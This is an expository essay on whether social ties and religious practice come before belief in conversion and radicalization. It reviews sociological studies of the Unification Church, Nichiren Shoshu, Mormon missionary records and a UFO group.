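# Whether practice and group membership come before belief in conversion and radicalization

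## What does it mean for practice or belonging to come before belief?

Sociologists who have watched sects and militant groups at close range have often described recruits who made friends in the group, or began to do what its members do, before they held its beliefs. Belief came later, sometimes much later and sometimes never. Most people assume the reverse order, in which a person meets a doctrine, finds it convincing and joins those who teach it. Lofland and Stark's *Becoming a World Saver* (1965), a study of a small millenarian sect on the American West Coast, is the best-known early account of religious recruitment through friendship, and scholars of protest movements and terrorism have made similar reports. Judging whether the pattern is real, and how much it matters, first requires defining some words that writers on the subject use loosely.

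An invented example shows how practice and belonging can come before belief. Ruth moves to a new city for a job in September. A colleague, Ellen, brings her to a Thursday supper in a house where members of a small religious group live, and by October Ruth goes every week, mostly for the company. In November she starts to join the evening chant because sitting through it in silence feels rude. In January she moves into the spare room and signs the membership book. In March she hands out leaflets at the station and answers passers-by in phrases she has picked up at meals. In April it occurs to her that the group's central teaching, that present troubles are debts from earlier lives, might be true. By the next September, while arguing with her brother on the phone, she notices that she is sure of it. A year later she teaches newcomers and can explain the whole system of teachings in order.

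*Affiliation* covers Ruth's ties to Ellen and the others and, from January, her membership; it implies nothing about what she thinks. Sociologists call a friendship like hers with Ellen an *affective bond*, a positive emotional tie between a recruit and a member. *Practice* is what a recruit does as a member. For Ruth this meant the meetings, the chant, the leaflets and the borrowed phrases; in other groups it can include a style of dress or, in a few, violence. *Doctrine* is the explicit set of beliefs and aims that a group teaches, usually called *ideology* when the group is political. *Recruitment* means joining a group and taking part in it, which Ruth had done by March. *Conversion* means a change in the beliefs and values by which a person interprets life, and hers took place between April and September. Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, require more than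 a change of opinion. For them, a convert exchanges one "universe of discourse" for another, meaning the system of shared meanings in which people organize their experience.

### Joining and converting

Much of the older research treats recruitment and conversion as one event. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies of religious groups and criticized researchers for mostly assuming that anyone who joined had also changed inside, so that studies said to be about converts were really about recruits. Greil and Rudy credit the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt with the argument that the two processes are separate, and their examples support this. One study of "conversion" to Mormonism contained no evidence that anybody's outlook had changed. An observer of the Hare Krishna movement suggested that people could commit to taking part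 long before they understood or embraced its teaching. Active members of a UFO cult continued to doubt what its leaders taught.

Confusing joining with converting makes it harder to tell whether belonging comes before belief. Suppose a researcher finds that people with a friend in a group are more likely to join it. If joining counts as converting, the finding can be misread as evidence that friendship produces belief, although nobody has measured belief. Snow and Machalek allow that membership may be necessary for conversion but think it is seldom if ever sufficient. They cite the historian A. D. Nock, who observed in 1933 that people often take part in rituals without fully adopting the values behind them.

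Public professions of faith have a date, but they are an unreliable way to date conversion because groups often press newcomers to make them in charged settings, and many who do so show little lasting change. Some groups also look for more than an early commitment. A leader in Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that Snow studied in America, explained that it was fairly easy to get a person to come to a discussion meeting, and that the person might then decide to receive the sacred scroll and start practising, but that the real test was whether the newcomer could then grasp even a little of what chanting meant. Rambo (1989) points out that each group defines "genuine" conversion by its own rules, so two groups could date the same person's conversion a year apart.

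Scholars of political violence have a similar disagreement about *radicalization*. The word means the process of becoming an extremist, but Neumann (2013), in *The trouble with radicalization*, shows that scholars and governments differ on where the process ends. Some place the end in ideas. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, for example, defined radicalization as a movement from mainstream beliefs to extremist views. Others place it in action, or include action as a later step. The British government's definition ran from support for terrorism to, in some cases, membership of a terrorist group. The sociologist Malthaner (2017), in *Radicalization*, also separates a change in aims and perceptions from a change in forms of action, and accepts that the word can cover both. It is safest to use two terms, radicalization of opinion and radicalization of action, as the psychologists Clark McCauley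 and Sophia Moskalenko do in their two-pyramids model. Separate terms let us say which change came first. If Ruth had joined a political group and broken into a laboratory with her housemates in March, she would have radicalized in action before she radicalized in opinion.

Neumann is wary of separating belief from action. He disagrees with John Horgan and Randy Borum, who argued that extremist belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for terrorism and that research should concentrate on how people come to act. Neumann answers that political violence can't be understood without the ideas behind it. Recruits to the Irish Republican Army blew up police stations while Tibetans resisted peacefully, and he thinks the difference lies at least partly in what the two nationalist movements taught. This is a good argument about movements, but it does much less to settle whether a particular person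 believed before joining. A young man could follow his brother into the IRA, learn the republican case for armed struggle afterwards, and still belong to an organization whose ideology explains why it plants bombs.

### Three claims in one word

"Before" also has more than one meaning. Someone who says that belonging comes before belief may mean that ties or practice came earlier in time. They may mean that ties or practice caused the belief, so that Ruth would never have come to believe without the suppers and the chanting. Or they may mean that ties or practice explain joining better than belief does, so that anyone who wants to know why Ruth signed the book and her neighbour did not should ask about their friends rather than their opinions.

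The first can be true while the other two are false. Suppose Ruth had bought a book by the group's founder in August, before she met Ellen, but didn't read it until April. She read it alone and it persuaded her, as it would have wherever she lived and whoever she knew. Her diary would still show friendship before chanting and chanting before belief, but neither the friendship nor the chanting would have helped produce the belief.

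Suppose Ellen has invited forty colleagues to supper over the years. All forty liked her, but only the three who already took past lives half seriously kept coming. All three had a friend in the group before they joined, and perhaps none would have joined without one. Yet they differed from the other thirty-seven in the outlook they brought with them.

The causal claim is about why people believe, while the explanatory claim is about why they join. Ruth might have joined for a cheap room and then come to believe through chanting. Or she might have joined entirely because of friendship and never come to believe.

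Each claim needs its own evidence. Dated records can show which came first. To show that the ties or practice had an effect, a researcher has to compare people who had them with similar people who didn't, or assign the ties or practice at random. To explain why people join, the researcher has to compare members with people who had the same ties but stayed out. A case study of members alone allows neither comparison, and Greil and Rudy give an example of how badly this can mislead. Max Heirich asked Catholic Pentecostals and a matched sample of non-Pentecostals about acute personal strain, and found no significant difference between them. Many theorists had treated such strain as a cause of conversion, and converts commonly say they experienced it before joining. The claim that friends in the group lead people to join has to be tested against non-members in the same way.

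Two old versions of the thesis belong in different places on this list. Blaise Pascal, in *Pascal's Pensées* (1958), the notes he left at his death in 1662 for a defence of Christianity, argues that an unbeliever has everything to gain by betting on God. The unbeliever accepts the argument but protests that he still cannot believe. Pascal tells him to act as if he believed, taking holy water and having masses said, as others who began where he is have done. Belief, Pascal says, will follow on its own. Pascal is making a causal claim about one person and offering it as a technique. His pupil is an odd example of practice before belief, though, because he has already reasoned his way to wanting the belief, whereas Ruth in November had no plan to acquire it.

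William Robertson Smith, a Scottish scholar of the ancient Near East, argued in *Lectures on the Religion of the Semites* (1889) that ancient religions mostly had no creed and consisted of institutions and practices. Rites were fixed and obligatory, while the stories explaining them varied and belief in them was optional. He concluded that in almost every case the myth had grown out of the ritual. This inference is weaker than it looks, because people who had forgotten the original reason for a rite could also end up with a fixed rite and several competing explanations. Even if he was right, his claim concerns the history of whole peoples and implies little about individuals, since a child born into such a people would meet the rite and its stories together.

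### How much belief, and when

Whether Ruth's belief came before or after her chanting depends on what counts as belief. Her grandmother used to talk about past lives, and Ruth never thought the idea absurd, so the doctrine was plausible to her from childhood. She first chanted in November, tentatively accepted the doctrine the following April, was convinced by September, and could state it a year after that. Two researchers could agree on all these facts and still publish opposite findings if one counted her early openness as belief and the other counted only her later acceptance.

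Nearly all the case studies that Greil and Rudy compared report that recruits leaned towards the group's view of things before they encountered the group. Two-thirds of the members of one occult church had already read at least one book on the occult, and over 95 per cent of the members of a breakaway Mormon group were already used to looking to religion for answers to their problems. Someone who thinks belief comes first could cite these recruits as evidence, but Greil and Rudy give the finding little weight. People join movements that make sense to them, as one would expect, and almost any two world-views share something, so a researcher who looks hard enough will find a match. Some recruits also change very little. The sociologist Richard Travisano kept the word "conversion" for a radical break and used "alternation" for a variation on what a person already thought, so in alternation the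 old beliefs resemble the new ones by definition.

The opposite error is to count only the top grade. Borum wrote that many terrorists are not "deep believers in a nuanced, extremist doctrine", and Neumann objects that hardly anybody in any movement is. A man may know little of jihadist theory and sincerely hold that the West is at war with Islam, and that may be enough to move him. Neumann goes through the four men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005, none of whom anyone has described as an ideologue:

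- Mohammed Khan, the ringleader, had promoted extremist causes for years.
- Germaine Lindsay listened every day to recordings of a notorious preacher, long before he met Khan.
- Shehzad Tanweer cared little for doctrinal detail but went regularly to extremist lectures with Khan.
- Hasib Hussain seems to have stumbled into the group, and apart from some approving remarks about Al-Qaeda at school he showed no sign of extremist conviction.

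If belief requires being able to explain the ideology, all four came to it late or never. At least three meet Neumann's more ordinary test, since they held political beliefs that influenced them, but Lindsay is the only one whose interest in such ideas Neumann clearly places before the tie to Khan.

The ability to state a group's doctrine will nearly always come after joining, because groups teach it mostly to people who have already joined, while a vague sympathy will nearly always come before. The useful debate is about whether tentative assent and conviction come before or after joining, and a study that does not establish when either began has not really addressed it.

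### The possible orders

Even once the terms are defined, there is no reason to expect everyone to follow the same sequence. John Lofland and Norman Skonovd held that the order depends on the type of conversion, as Lehtsaar (1999) summarizes in *Transformations in religious experience*. In an "intellectual" conversion, a person investigates religious alternatives alone, is convinced, and only then seeks out a group. In an "affectional" conversion, the person first grows fond of some members, then attends, and has the conversion experience as a result of attending.

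Practice can also come before belief, and it is distinct from friendship because either can occur without the other. A paid singer in a church choir, for example, can worship every Sunday without faith or friends in the parish. Juliette Galonnier, in a chapter of Balzacq and Settoul's *Radicalization in Theory and Practice* (2022), describes how David Bromley and Anson Shupe reversed the usual explanation. In the usual account, a person's needs lead to new beliefs, and then to practice and a place in the group. In Bromley and Shupe's account, novices meet a group, try out the role of a believer, and adopt the beliefs if the role suits them.

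Belief, practice and membership may also develop together. In *Radicalization of Global Islamist Terrorists* (2007), his testimony to a US Senate committee, the psychiatrist Marc Sageman named four elements in the making of Islamist terrorists: moral outrage, a particular interpretation of the world, personal experiences that fit the interpretation, and mobilization through networks. He insisted that these were not sequential stages. In his account, cliques of friends radicalized together, encouraging one another. Because the group and its doctrine were still forming as its members radicalized, which came first may depend only on when the observer started watching.

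Some converts report that belief came first. Lehtsaar surveyed 94 people who had joined churches in Estonia between 1992 and 1994, asking them to rate 52 possible reasons from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). "Joining was the visible reflection of my religious convictions" averaged 1.83, among the twelve strongest reasons, while personal contact with members ranked in the middle. Lehtsaar concluded that joining was a consequence of conviction, but warned that respondents may have wanted to make a good impression.

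These accounts are also retrospective, and Greil and Rudy advise trusting such accounts more for events than for motives or feelings. For example, one of the twelve strongest reasons the Estonians gave for joining, with an average of 1.70, was "After joining I experienced divine cleansing".

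## Do religious recruits make friends in a group before they accept its doctrine?

Researchers can avoid relying on converts' memories only by observing people while they are still making up their minds. Lofland and Stark did this with some of the first American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. The followers believed that God would restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Most of them lived together, paid their wages into a common fund and spent their spare time looking for more converts.

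The sociologists Lofland and Stark observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, and less intensively for another year. They interviewed converts, converts' families and workmates, and people who had shown interest but never converted. By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts, and the sociologists had complete information on 15 of them.

"Miss Lee", a former professor from Seoul, brought Moon's message to a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 (her name and those of her recruits are pseudonyms). Her early public talks won no converts, according to the sociologist Sean Everton (2013) in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* She did better with Bertha, a young mother who had just moved to the area and who became her friend. Two neighbours with whom Bertha spent much of her time, Minnie Mae and Alice, followed her into the group. So did Alice's husband Merwin,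 and then Merwin's friend and workmate Elmer.

From these and later cases Lofland and Stark drew up seven conditions. A person who becomes an active worker for the group:

1. has felt acutely frustrated for a long time;
2. tends to explain troubles in religious terms, rather than psychiatric or political ones;
3. finds the conventional churches inadequate and is searching for something better;
4. meets the group at a turning point, such as a move, a business failure or the end of a college course;
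5. has or forms an affective bond with at least one member;
6. has no close ties outside the group that would hold them back, or manages to neutralize them;
7. spends time with members every day.

Lofland and Stark thought that all seven conditions were necessary and that together they were enough. They also warned that the order in time could vary, because they were concerned with when each condition became active. Merwin, for example, had married Alice before either of them met Miss Lee, but the marriage could only start to draw him towards the group once Alice was interested. The numbering of the conditions therefore doesn't show whether friendship came before belief, which has to be judged from the individual cases.

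Lester's case is the best of these because an observer heard his doubts while he still had them, so the evidence doesn't depend on his memory. Lester, a graduate student in linguistics who had dropped out of a Lutheran seminary, became strongly attached to Miss Lee. For some weeks after he turned his life over to her, he still could not reconcile her teaching with his intellect. He told the observer that she kept answering his questions and that he was beginning to resolve the problems he had found in the doctrine.

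Miss Lee described her own conversion in much the same way. In Korea in 1954 she was bedridden with a kidney disease when her servant took her to see Moon. She recovered, felt a new liveliness among his followers, and moved into his house to enjoy his company, although she "could not agree with the message intellectually". She decided only later that it was true. Her story fits the pattern well, but she told it years afterwards, and as a missionary she may have liked a story in which the intellect finally gives way to the spirit for reasons other than its accuracy.

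Lofland and Stark concluded that the last step in conversion was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Decades later, in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark went further and wrote that doctrine had played a "very minor initial role". He said that converts later insisted belief had been central, but that he and Lofland knew better because they had watched the same people before and during their conversions. They can't have watched everyone in their 1965 paper convert. Bertha, Minnie Mae, Alice, Merwin and Elmer had all converted by the end of 1960, more than a year before the observation began, and the paper draws heavily on their life stories. For these five, Lofland and Stark relied on what people remembered, as other researchers did.

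Their evidence also shows a more complicated order than friendship first and belief second. They distinguished *verbal converts*, who sincerely professed the doctrine but did nothing for the group, from *total converts*, who gave it their time and money. Four people remained verbal converts. The five in the Northwest professed belief many months before they became total converts, which happened after Miss Lee moved in with Alice and Merwin, a few dozen yards from Bertha's and Minnie Mae's houses. A German woman resisted moving from her private apartment to the group's communal house for 11 months. Within two months of moving, she went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

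Moon's followers typically made friends with members first, then tentatively agreed with what their friends taught, and only then took up the full round of work and communal life. Unlike Ruth in the invented example, who handed out leaflets before the teaching struck her as possibly true, they usually had some belief before they did anything so demanding. Their conviction grew a great deal once they lived with other members.

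### What recruits already believed

Before they met the group, all the converts whom Lofland and Stark studied already believed that spirits from a supernatural realm intervened in the material world, and that everything existed for a purpose, so each person had been put on earth to do a particular job. Lofland and Stark considered this broad agreement with the group necessary, but not agreement on more specific beliefs. Most of the converts had expected a vague "New Age" to arrive gradually, and they came to believe in an imminent end of the world only when they converted.

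Several people met the other conditions for conversion but understood their troubles in psychiatric terms, and they did not convert. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, unable to decide which account of himself to accept. If friendship alone had been enough, a psychiatric outlook should not have stopped these people. So recruits made friends in the group before they accepted Moon's doctrine, but they already believed in spirits and a cosmic plan, and that earlier belief seems to have affected who would listen to the doctrine.

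Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the seven conditions on the Buddhist movement Nichiren Shoshu. Snow took part in one of its local cells for a year and a half. They also randomly sampled 504 members' testimonies from the movement's newspaper, covering 1966 to 1974 except for two years they could not obtain. Of these, 330 contained enough information to classify how the member had joined and how they had dealt with problems before.

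Only 72 of the 330, or 22 per cent, had looked to religion or the occult. The largest group, 35 per cent, had turned to physical remedies such as drugs, alcohol, diet or exercise. Another 12 per cent had relied on therapy and 10 per cent on politics. The remaining 21 per cent described themselves as hippies, drifters and the like. Snow and Phillips concluded that a matching outlook may help a person convert but is not necessary.

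Those figures probably understate how many recruits were open to the teaching. Each person was put in a single category, so someone who had experimented with drugs and also half believed in karma could easily have been counted only as a drug user. Greil and Rudy similarly argued that Snow and Phillips's measures were unlikely to detect a disposition to find Nichiren Shoshu appealing. Still, Lofland himself retreated on this point. By 1978, Snow and Phillips report, he had observed that people with no previous interest in religion had been joining movements such as the Unification Church in noticeable numbers since the late 1960s.

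Greil and Rudy's finding on prior leanings is weaker than their text suggests. The text says recruits had such leanings in nine of ten case studies, but the summary table shows only six clear cases. It lists none for the Mormons and Nichiren Shoshu, and puts the Unification Church and Crusade House, a fundamentalist Christian residence, between yes and no. On either count, most of the groups drew people who already leaned their way.

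Stark eventually gave doctrine a larger role too. He noticed that Mormonism usually grew faster in Christian societies than elsewhere, and explained this by what he called *religious capital*, a person's mastery of a particular religious culture. People who change religion try to keep as much of this capital as they can, so they prefer a new faith that resembles the one they know. People with no religious commitment, or only a nominal one, are the most likely to convert because they have little to lose. On this view, a friend may introduce someone to a religion, but that person is much more likely to join if it resembles what they have learned since childhood.

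### How many recruits come through someone they know

The best-known finding of Snow and Phillips's study is that most members joined through people they knew. Of the 330 members, 190 had come in through friends and 80 through relatives, 82 per cent in all. Strangers had approached the other 60, mostly in the street. The pattern was similar in the cell that Snow attended. Of its fifteen most active members, ten had joined through friends or acquaintances, two through a husband or wife, one through another relative and two through strangers.

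The movement deliberately encouraged friendships after recruitment. The member who had brought in a newcomer normally became that person's group leader, with instructions to build a warm and close relationship, answer questions, visit the newcomer at home and bring him or her to meetings. Snow knew some of the people whom strangers had recruited, and he and Phillips judged that these recruits too converted only if they became attached to somebody in the cell.

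People could also become members well before they had faith. A middle-aged nurse wrote that she had belonged for some time, and had kept chanting through problems at work and with her son, before a convention in San Diego gave her "a real faith in the practice". She wrote this in retrospect, but her account is somewhat more credible because converts usually like to say that they saw the truth early.

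The 82 per cent figure shows that most members knew somebody in the movement before they had any contact with it themselves. It is less surprising that they knew this person before they accepted the doctrine, since few Americans in the 1960s had any other way to hear of Nichiren Shoshu. The figure can't show that these ties explain why people joined, because Snow and Phillips did not count the members' friends who never went to a meeting.

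Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge came closer to supplying the missing figure in *Networks of Faith* (1980). They used Mormon records of missionary contacts in the state of Washington in 1976 and 1977, which included the failures. Everton (2013) gives the results:

| How the missionaries met the person | Contacts that led to joining |
|---|---|
| Door to door, with no Mormon friend or relative involved | 0.1 per cent |
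| Referral by a Mormon whom the missionaries did not name | 7 per cent |
| Referral by a Mormon whom they did name | 8 per cent |
| Meeting in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | About 50 per cent |

Friendship can't explain all of the difference between one in a thousand and one in two. A person who agrees to meet missionaries in a friend's living room has already accepted an invitation to hear about the religion, while a person who opens the front door to two strangers has not. Many of those in the living room may have become interested months earlier, and it is unclear from the records whether friendship made them interested or whether Mormons tended to invite friends who already were.

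The church also planned for friendship to come before doctrine. An article in its official magazine advised members to form close friendships with non-Mormons, avoid or play down religion while doing so, and bring up their own faith only later. Moon's followers did something similar when they posed as seekers at religious gatherings. Lester was looking for converts at one such retreat when a young housewife felt a sudden love for him. He took her to the beach and told her that the messiah was already on earth. When recruiters withhold the doctrine until a friendship has formed, friendship will come first in nearly every case, whatever would have happened if they had begun with the doctrine.

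John Seggar and Phillip Kunz's 1972 study of Mormons, one of Greil and Rudy's ten cases, reported to the contrary that bonds with members were not an important feature of joining in their sample. Snow and Phillips distrust the study because it relied entirely on structured interviews after the fact, and missionary records are probably a better guide to who introduced whom. Greil and Rudy also discount it because it lacks evidence of any change in outlook. But Stark and Bainbridge have no such evidence either. Their percentages are about joining the church, so a reader who rejects one study as evidence about belief should also reject the other.

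In *Networks and Religion*, a review of the research, Everton nevertheless thinks that recruitment through social ties is about as close to a law as social science gets. He cites work by David Snow and colleagues in which the Hare Krishnas were the only group that did not recruit mainly through friends and relatives. The Hare Krishnas required members to break their outside ties, which left them few friends to recruit, so they looked for strangers in public places instead. Yet Greil and Rudy still list emotional bonds as part of conversion to Hare Krishna, which suggests that friendships formed after first contact can play much the same role.

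Later studies mostly agree. David Smilde found in 2005 that most converts to evangelical Christianity in Venezuela had come through social ties, although other factors sometimes played a part. Research on China is less settled. Vala and O'Brien argued in 2007 that illegal house churches recruited a substantial number of people from outside their members' networks. Stark and Wang later found that 90 per cent of rural Chinese Christians had first met Christianity through family, acquaintances or neighbours, but this is a broad category in a village, where nearly everybody is an acquaintance or a neighbour. Everton complains that few studies of religion map a whole network and that most use survey questions instead.

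Erin (2015), in *Egocentric Conversion Social Networks*, mapped the personal ties of 30 converts to Islam in the United States and 30 people in a control group. People converted through weak ties to Muslims in Michigan, which has a large Muslim community, and through strong ties in Kentucky, where the community is smaller. If this pattern holds more widely, an affective bond in Lofland and Stark's sense is one of several kinds of tie that can lead to conversion, and a slight acquaintance may be enough where a religion is already familiar. Erin also found that conversion itself changes who is in a convert's social circle, so a researcher who asks only about present friends will overstate how many of them the convert had before converting.

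### Friends outside the group

Ties to people outside a group can also keep someone from joining. During Lofland and Stark's observation, a newly married university student began to accept Moon's message as he grew close to Lester and Miss Lee. His wife tried to go along with it but was nervous and embarrassed at the meetings. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with the group. He still thought the message was probably true, and it took months for the last of his belief to fade.

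The student's belief grew along with his friendships in the group and faded only some time after he gave them up, so it did not simply depend on whose company he kept from day to day. He left even though he accepted the doctrine and had friends in the group, because his attachment to his marriage was stronger. Stark later generalized this into the proposition that people convert when their attachments to members outweigh their attachments to non-members. But nobody can measure the two beforehand, so the judgment that the student's marriage was the stronger attachment may rest only on the fact that he left.

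A comparison of joiners with non-joiners gives the idea some independent support. Greil and Rudy report that Marc Galanter studied people who attended a Unification Church workshop and found that those who considered joining but decided against it had more outside affiliations than those who joined. Joiners also had a stronger need for affiliation, so part of the difference lay in the people themselves.

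Members of Nichiren Shoshu, by contrast, went on living at home and kept their jobs, and the movement urged them to maintain their friendships with non-members, who were all possible recruits. Its teaching also led members to blame themselves for their quarrels, and some said they got on better with a roommate or parent as a result. Snow and Phillips suggested that a group needs to weaken its members' outside ties if it is communal or the public regards it as peculiar, but that a respectable, non-communal group can make use of those ties.

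Greil and Rudy's comparison supports that suggestion. They classed five of their ten groups as stigmatized: the Unification Church, Hare Krishna, the Divine Light Mission, a communal group of "Jesus People", and a flying-saucer group. They considered the other five respectable. They judged the groups more by how members lived than by what they believed, so the respectable ones included an occult church whose members held ordinary middle-class jobs.

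| Condition in Greil and Rudy's summary | Five stigmatized groups | Five respectable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits already leaned towards the group's outlook | 4, and 1 in part | 2, and 1 in part |
| Recruits were already searching for a religion | 5 | 1 |
| Recruits had weak outside ties or gave them up | 5 | 1 |
| Bonds with members were important | 4 | 4 |
| Intensive interaction with members was important | 5 | 4, with no evidence on the Mormons |

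Searching and weak outside ties correlate almost perfectly with a group's being stigmatized. Greil and Rudy's explanation is that people can come across a respectable group through a friend or cousin without looking for anything, but seldom find a stigmatized one unless they are searching. Friends outside a stigmatized group are also more likely to argue against it. Bonds with members, by contrast, were equally common in both kinds of group. Greil and Rudy go slightly further in their text than in the table, saying that intensive interaction was important in all ten groups. They include the flying-saucer group because it demanded total involvement, even though it discouraged members from spending time with one another.

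The agreement across such different groups is impressive, but each entry is a judgment about a whole group, which Greil and Rudy often had to take on trust from a researcher who used his or her own definitions. A researcher could find that bonds were important to conversion without establishing that they came before belief. The "eight out of ten" figure therefore counts groups in which friendship mattered and doesn't show how many converts made friends before they believed.

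### Recruits who joined without friends

The flying-saucer group is the strongest exception. Its leaders, a middle-aged man and woman who called themselves Bo and Peep, taught that people could leave the planet aboard UFOs for a physical heaven if they gave up their families, possessions and human emotions. About 35 people signed up after a single meeting in Oregon. Shortly afterwards, the sociologists Balch and Taylor joined as hidden observers. They travelled with the group for seven weeks and interviewed 31 former members six months later (*Seekers and Saucers*, 1977).

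Bo and Peep attracted perhaps 150 followers within seven months, more than 100 of them at four meetings. Recruits usually had less than six hours' contact with any member before they decided. Those who agreed to join then had to reach a camp on their own, often a day's drive away. Nine recruits once had four days to get to a post office 800 miles away, where they would find directions to the camp written in the Zip Code book, and all nine arrived. At the camp, the group discouraged friendship even between partners assigned by Bo and Peep, because it considered friendship too human.

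Balch and Taylor attribute this to what the recruits already believed. Most had spent years moving between spiritual teachings, in a loose social world where people took reincarnation, psychic powers and flying saucers for granted. One Oregon recruit said of Bo's talk, "He told me a lot of things I already knew". A 14-year-old member who had come with his parents had been reading about mysticism for over a year. Joining such a group was respectable in that world, and many recruits had friends who encouraged them to go. Balch and Taylor found that seeking was a role people learned from others and could be proud of, whereas Lofland and Stark had pictured the religious seeker as someone floundering.

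Ties may have mattered more among these recruits than Balch and Taylor allow. Good evidence supports their claim that recruits had no bonds with existing members, but recruits could have had bonds with one another. One meeting in northern Arizona produced nine new members, eight of them from a town of fewer than 500 people. Those eight were unlikely to be strangers, and some may well have gone because a friend was going.

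Snow and Phillips pointed out that Balch and Taylor themselves denied that recruits to Bo and Peep's group were converts in the true sense, because joining had not overturned their view of life. The recruits saw it as the next step in a search they had already begun. Snow and Phillips argued that if the recruits had ever converted, it was to the wider metaphysical outlook, before they met Bo and Peep. Since joining the group was not a conversion, the case can't show that people convert without having friends in the group.

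This is a fair point, but it makes the claim about friendship much harder to test. Whenever somebody joins a group without knowing anyone in it, a defender of the claim can say that the real conversion happened earlier. Nobody had studied how these seekers first acquired their outlook, so it is unknown whether they learned it from friends, from parents or from books read alone. The same rule would also cast doubt on Lofland and Stark's converts. They too believed in active spirits, and some had gone from one occult group to another, yet Snow and Phillips do not suggest that their conversions should be excluded.

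Balch and Taylor proposed that recruits may need strong support from members only when joining requires them to replace one set of beliefs with a very different one. A seeker who already expects messages from space can act on a lecture, but someone who has never taken such things seriously will need a better reason to keep listening, such as liking the speaker. Lofland also came to think that he had portrayed converts as too passive. In the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion* entry, the sociologist James Richardson quotes Lofland's 1978 advice to study how people "go about converting themselves". Snow and Phillips accepted that most converts had some interest to begin with. They wanted to explain how a mild interest became a consuming one, and they still attributed the change to the time newcomers spent with members.

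Even in the UFO group, ties affected who stayed. New members were most likely to leave in their first week, usually because they were lonely or could not cut themselves off from friends and relatives. Stark and Bainbridge found a similar effect in a doomsday group that had grown mainly through families. Only 14 per cent of the leaders' direct relatives left, against 25 per cent of those with a more distant family connection and two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group. Bo and Peep's followers had joined without such family ties or friends in the group. Few had been wholly convinced when they first heard the message, and they were still unsure when they joined that the spaceships would come.

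## Do religious recruits act as believers before they believe?

Bo and Peep's followers had doubts, but in camp they soon spoke and behaved so alike that one early recruit, on arriving, thought of "zombie land". In the late 1970s some sociologists proposed the *role account* of such changes, in which a recruit learns what members do and say and performs it, much as a new soldier learns to behave like a soldier. Belief may come later or not at all. This explanation is simpler than brainwashing, which journalists often put forward on the assumption that people who suddenly act differently must also think differently.

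In *Just a Few Years Seem Like a Lifetime*, Bromley and Shupe (1979) thought that the role account was closest to the usual account, which starts from a person's needs, in how it described the first contact between a person and a group. In the role account, though, that contact only begins the process, and later changes depend on the person's inclinations and other members' encouragement. People's behaviour changed dramatically when they became active members, but Bromley and Shupe warned against treating this as a change of mind. They also noticed that scholars usually find "alienation" only in people who join unconventional religions, which suggests that the diagnosis depends partly on the group's reputation.

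### Seven weeks in Bo and Peep's camp

The most detailed evidence for the role account comes from *Looking Behind the Scenes in a Religious Cult* (Balch, 1980). Balch spent seven weeks as a covert member of the UFO group and interviewed 36 people who had left it. He thought he probably could not have written the paper without posing as a member, because members hid their doubts from outsiders and often from one another.

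Bo and Peep liked to tell audiences that there were no rules, but they gave members a fairly specific list of guidelines. Members gave up sex, drugs, singing and idle talk about the past. Each had a partner, usually of the opposite sex, whom they were not supposed to leave for more than 15 or 20 minutes. They spent several hours a day "tuning in" to heavenly beings called the Fathers by sitting quietly with their eyes closed. They also learned a special vocabulary. A "vehicle" could be a car or a human body, and a "hit" was a message from the Fathers. Members prefaced opinions that others might find too human with "it may be a spirit, but".

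Recruits quickly learned to act like members. Nine others arrived on the same day as Balch, and he could not tell them from established members because they were already using the group's jargon. He noticed their mistakes only after he had learned the jargon himself. His partner, anxious to do everything right, spent her first evening going from campsite to campsite to ask about the rules.

Some of what sounded like belief was figurative. One man said that the Father spoke to him as clearly as he himself was speaking at that moment, but later admitted that he didn't hear any words. A 19-year-old woman claimed to see a glow around everyone who was following Bo and Peep's programme. Balch was following it without believing in it, so unless she saw a glow around him too, she was speaking figuratively.

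His partner confided that when she tried to tune in, she only thought about tuning in, and nothing ever happened. Yet at meetings she talked about her "hits" and "flashes" as if she had a clear connection. When she left the group, other members were shocked because she had always seemed so well in tune.

Two other members, a man and a woman, were due to present the message at one of the largest public meetings. The day before, they left camp to get in tune with the Father but went to a Robert Redford film instead. After the meeting they ran the camp that received new recruits. The woman later admitted that she had stopped believing in Bo and Peep by then, but she had carried out her duties faithfully because she didn't think she had the right to turn others against them. Her partner was known as one of the most "tuned in" people in the group. He had been a piano tuner and kept an expensive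 set of tools in his car so that he could go back to work if the leaders' promised death and resurrection didn't happen.

Conviction rose and fell even among long-standing members. One described moving between "murkiness and light", and stayed for more than a year after saying so. Doubters had good reasons to keep acting like believers. Bo and Peep discouraged open questioning, and a member who had not broken with the group could return to full belief if some event proved the leaders right. Others had given up too much to leave easily. A man of 58 who had left his wife and home was dismayed by the "bunch of flakes" he found in camp, but he stayed for a while because he had cut so many ties.

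Balch concluded that the first step in conversion to such groups is learning to act like a convert, and that genuine conviction develops later behind a show of total commitment. His evidence supports the first claim much better than the second. He saw recruits adopt the role within hours and found several people performing it without conviction. But in seven weeks he had little time to see a performance turn into belief, and everyone he interviewed had left. Former members may remember their doubts more readily than their faith, and anyone whose doubts had gone for good was probably still in the group. The woman who went to the cinema had apparently believed at first and kept performing after she stopped believing.

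Most of the recruits were experienced seekers, and they already had some belief when they started. They saw many truths in the message but doubted other parts of it, and they acted certain before they were. A person who thinks a spaceship might come, and behaves as though it definitely will, is acting ahead of belief but already partly believes.

### Agreeing to try the chant

Nichiren Shoshu, the Buddhist movement, asked for much less at the start. Snow and Phillips describe how a newcomer entered:

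1. A member persuaded the newcomer to come to a discussion meeting. Each local cell held these four evenings a week, to give visitors the best possible reasons to receive a sacred scroll and begin chanting.
2. If the newcomer agreed to give chanting a try, priests performed an initiation ceremony at a regional temple.
3. The scroll went into a shrine in the newcomer's home.
4. The recruiter, now the newcomer's group leader, corrected the chanting and took the newcomer out to recruit in public places. The leader also served as a model of how members thought and talked about the world in general.

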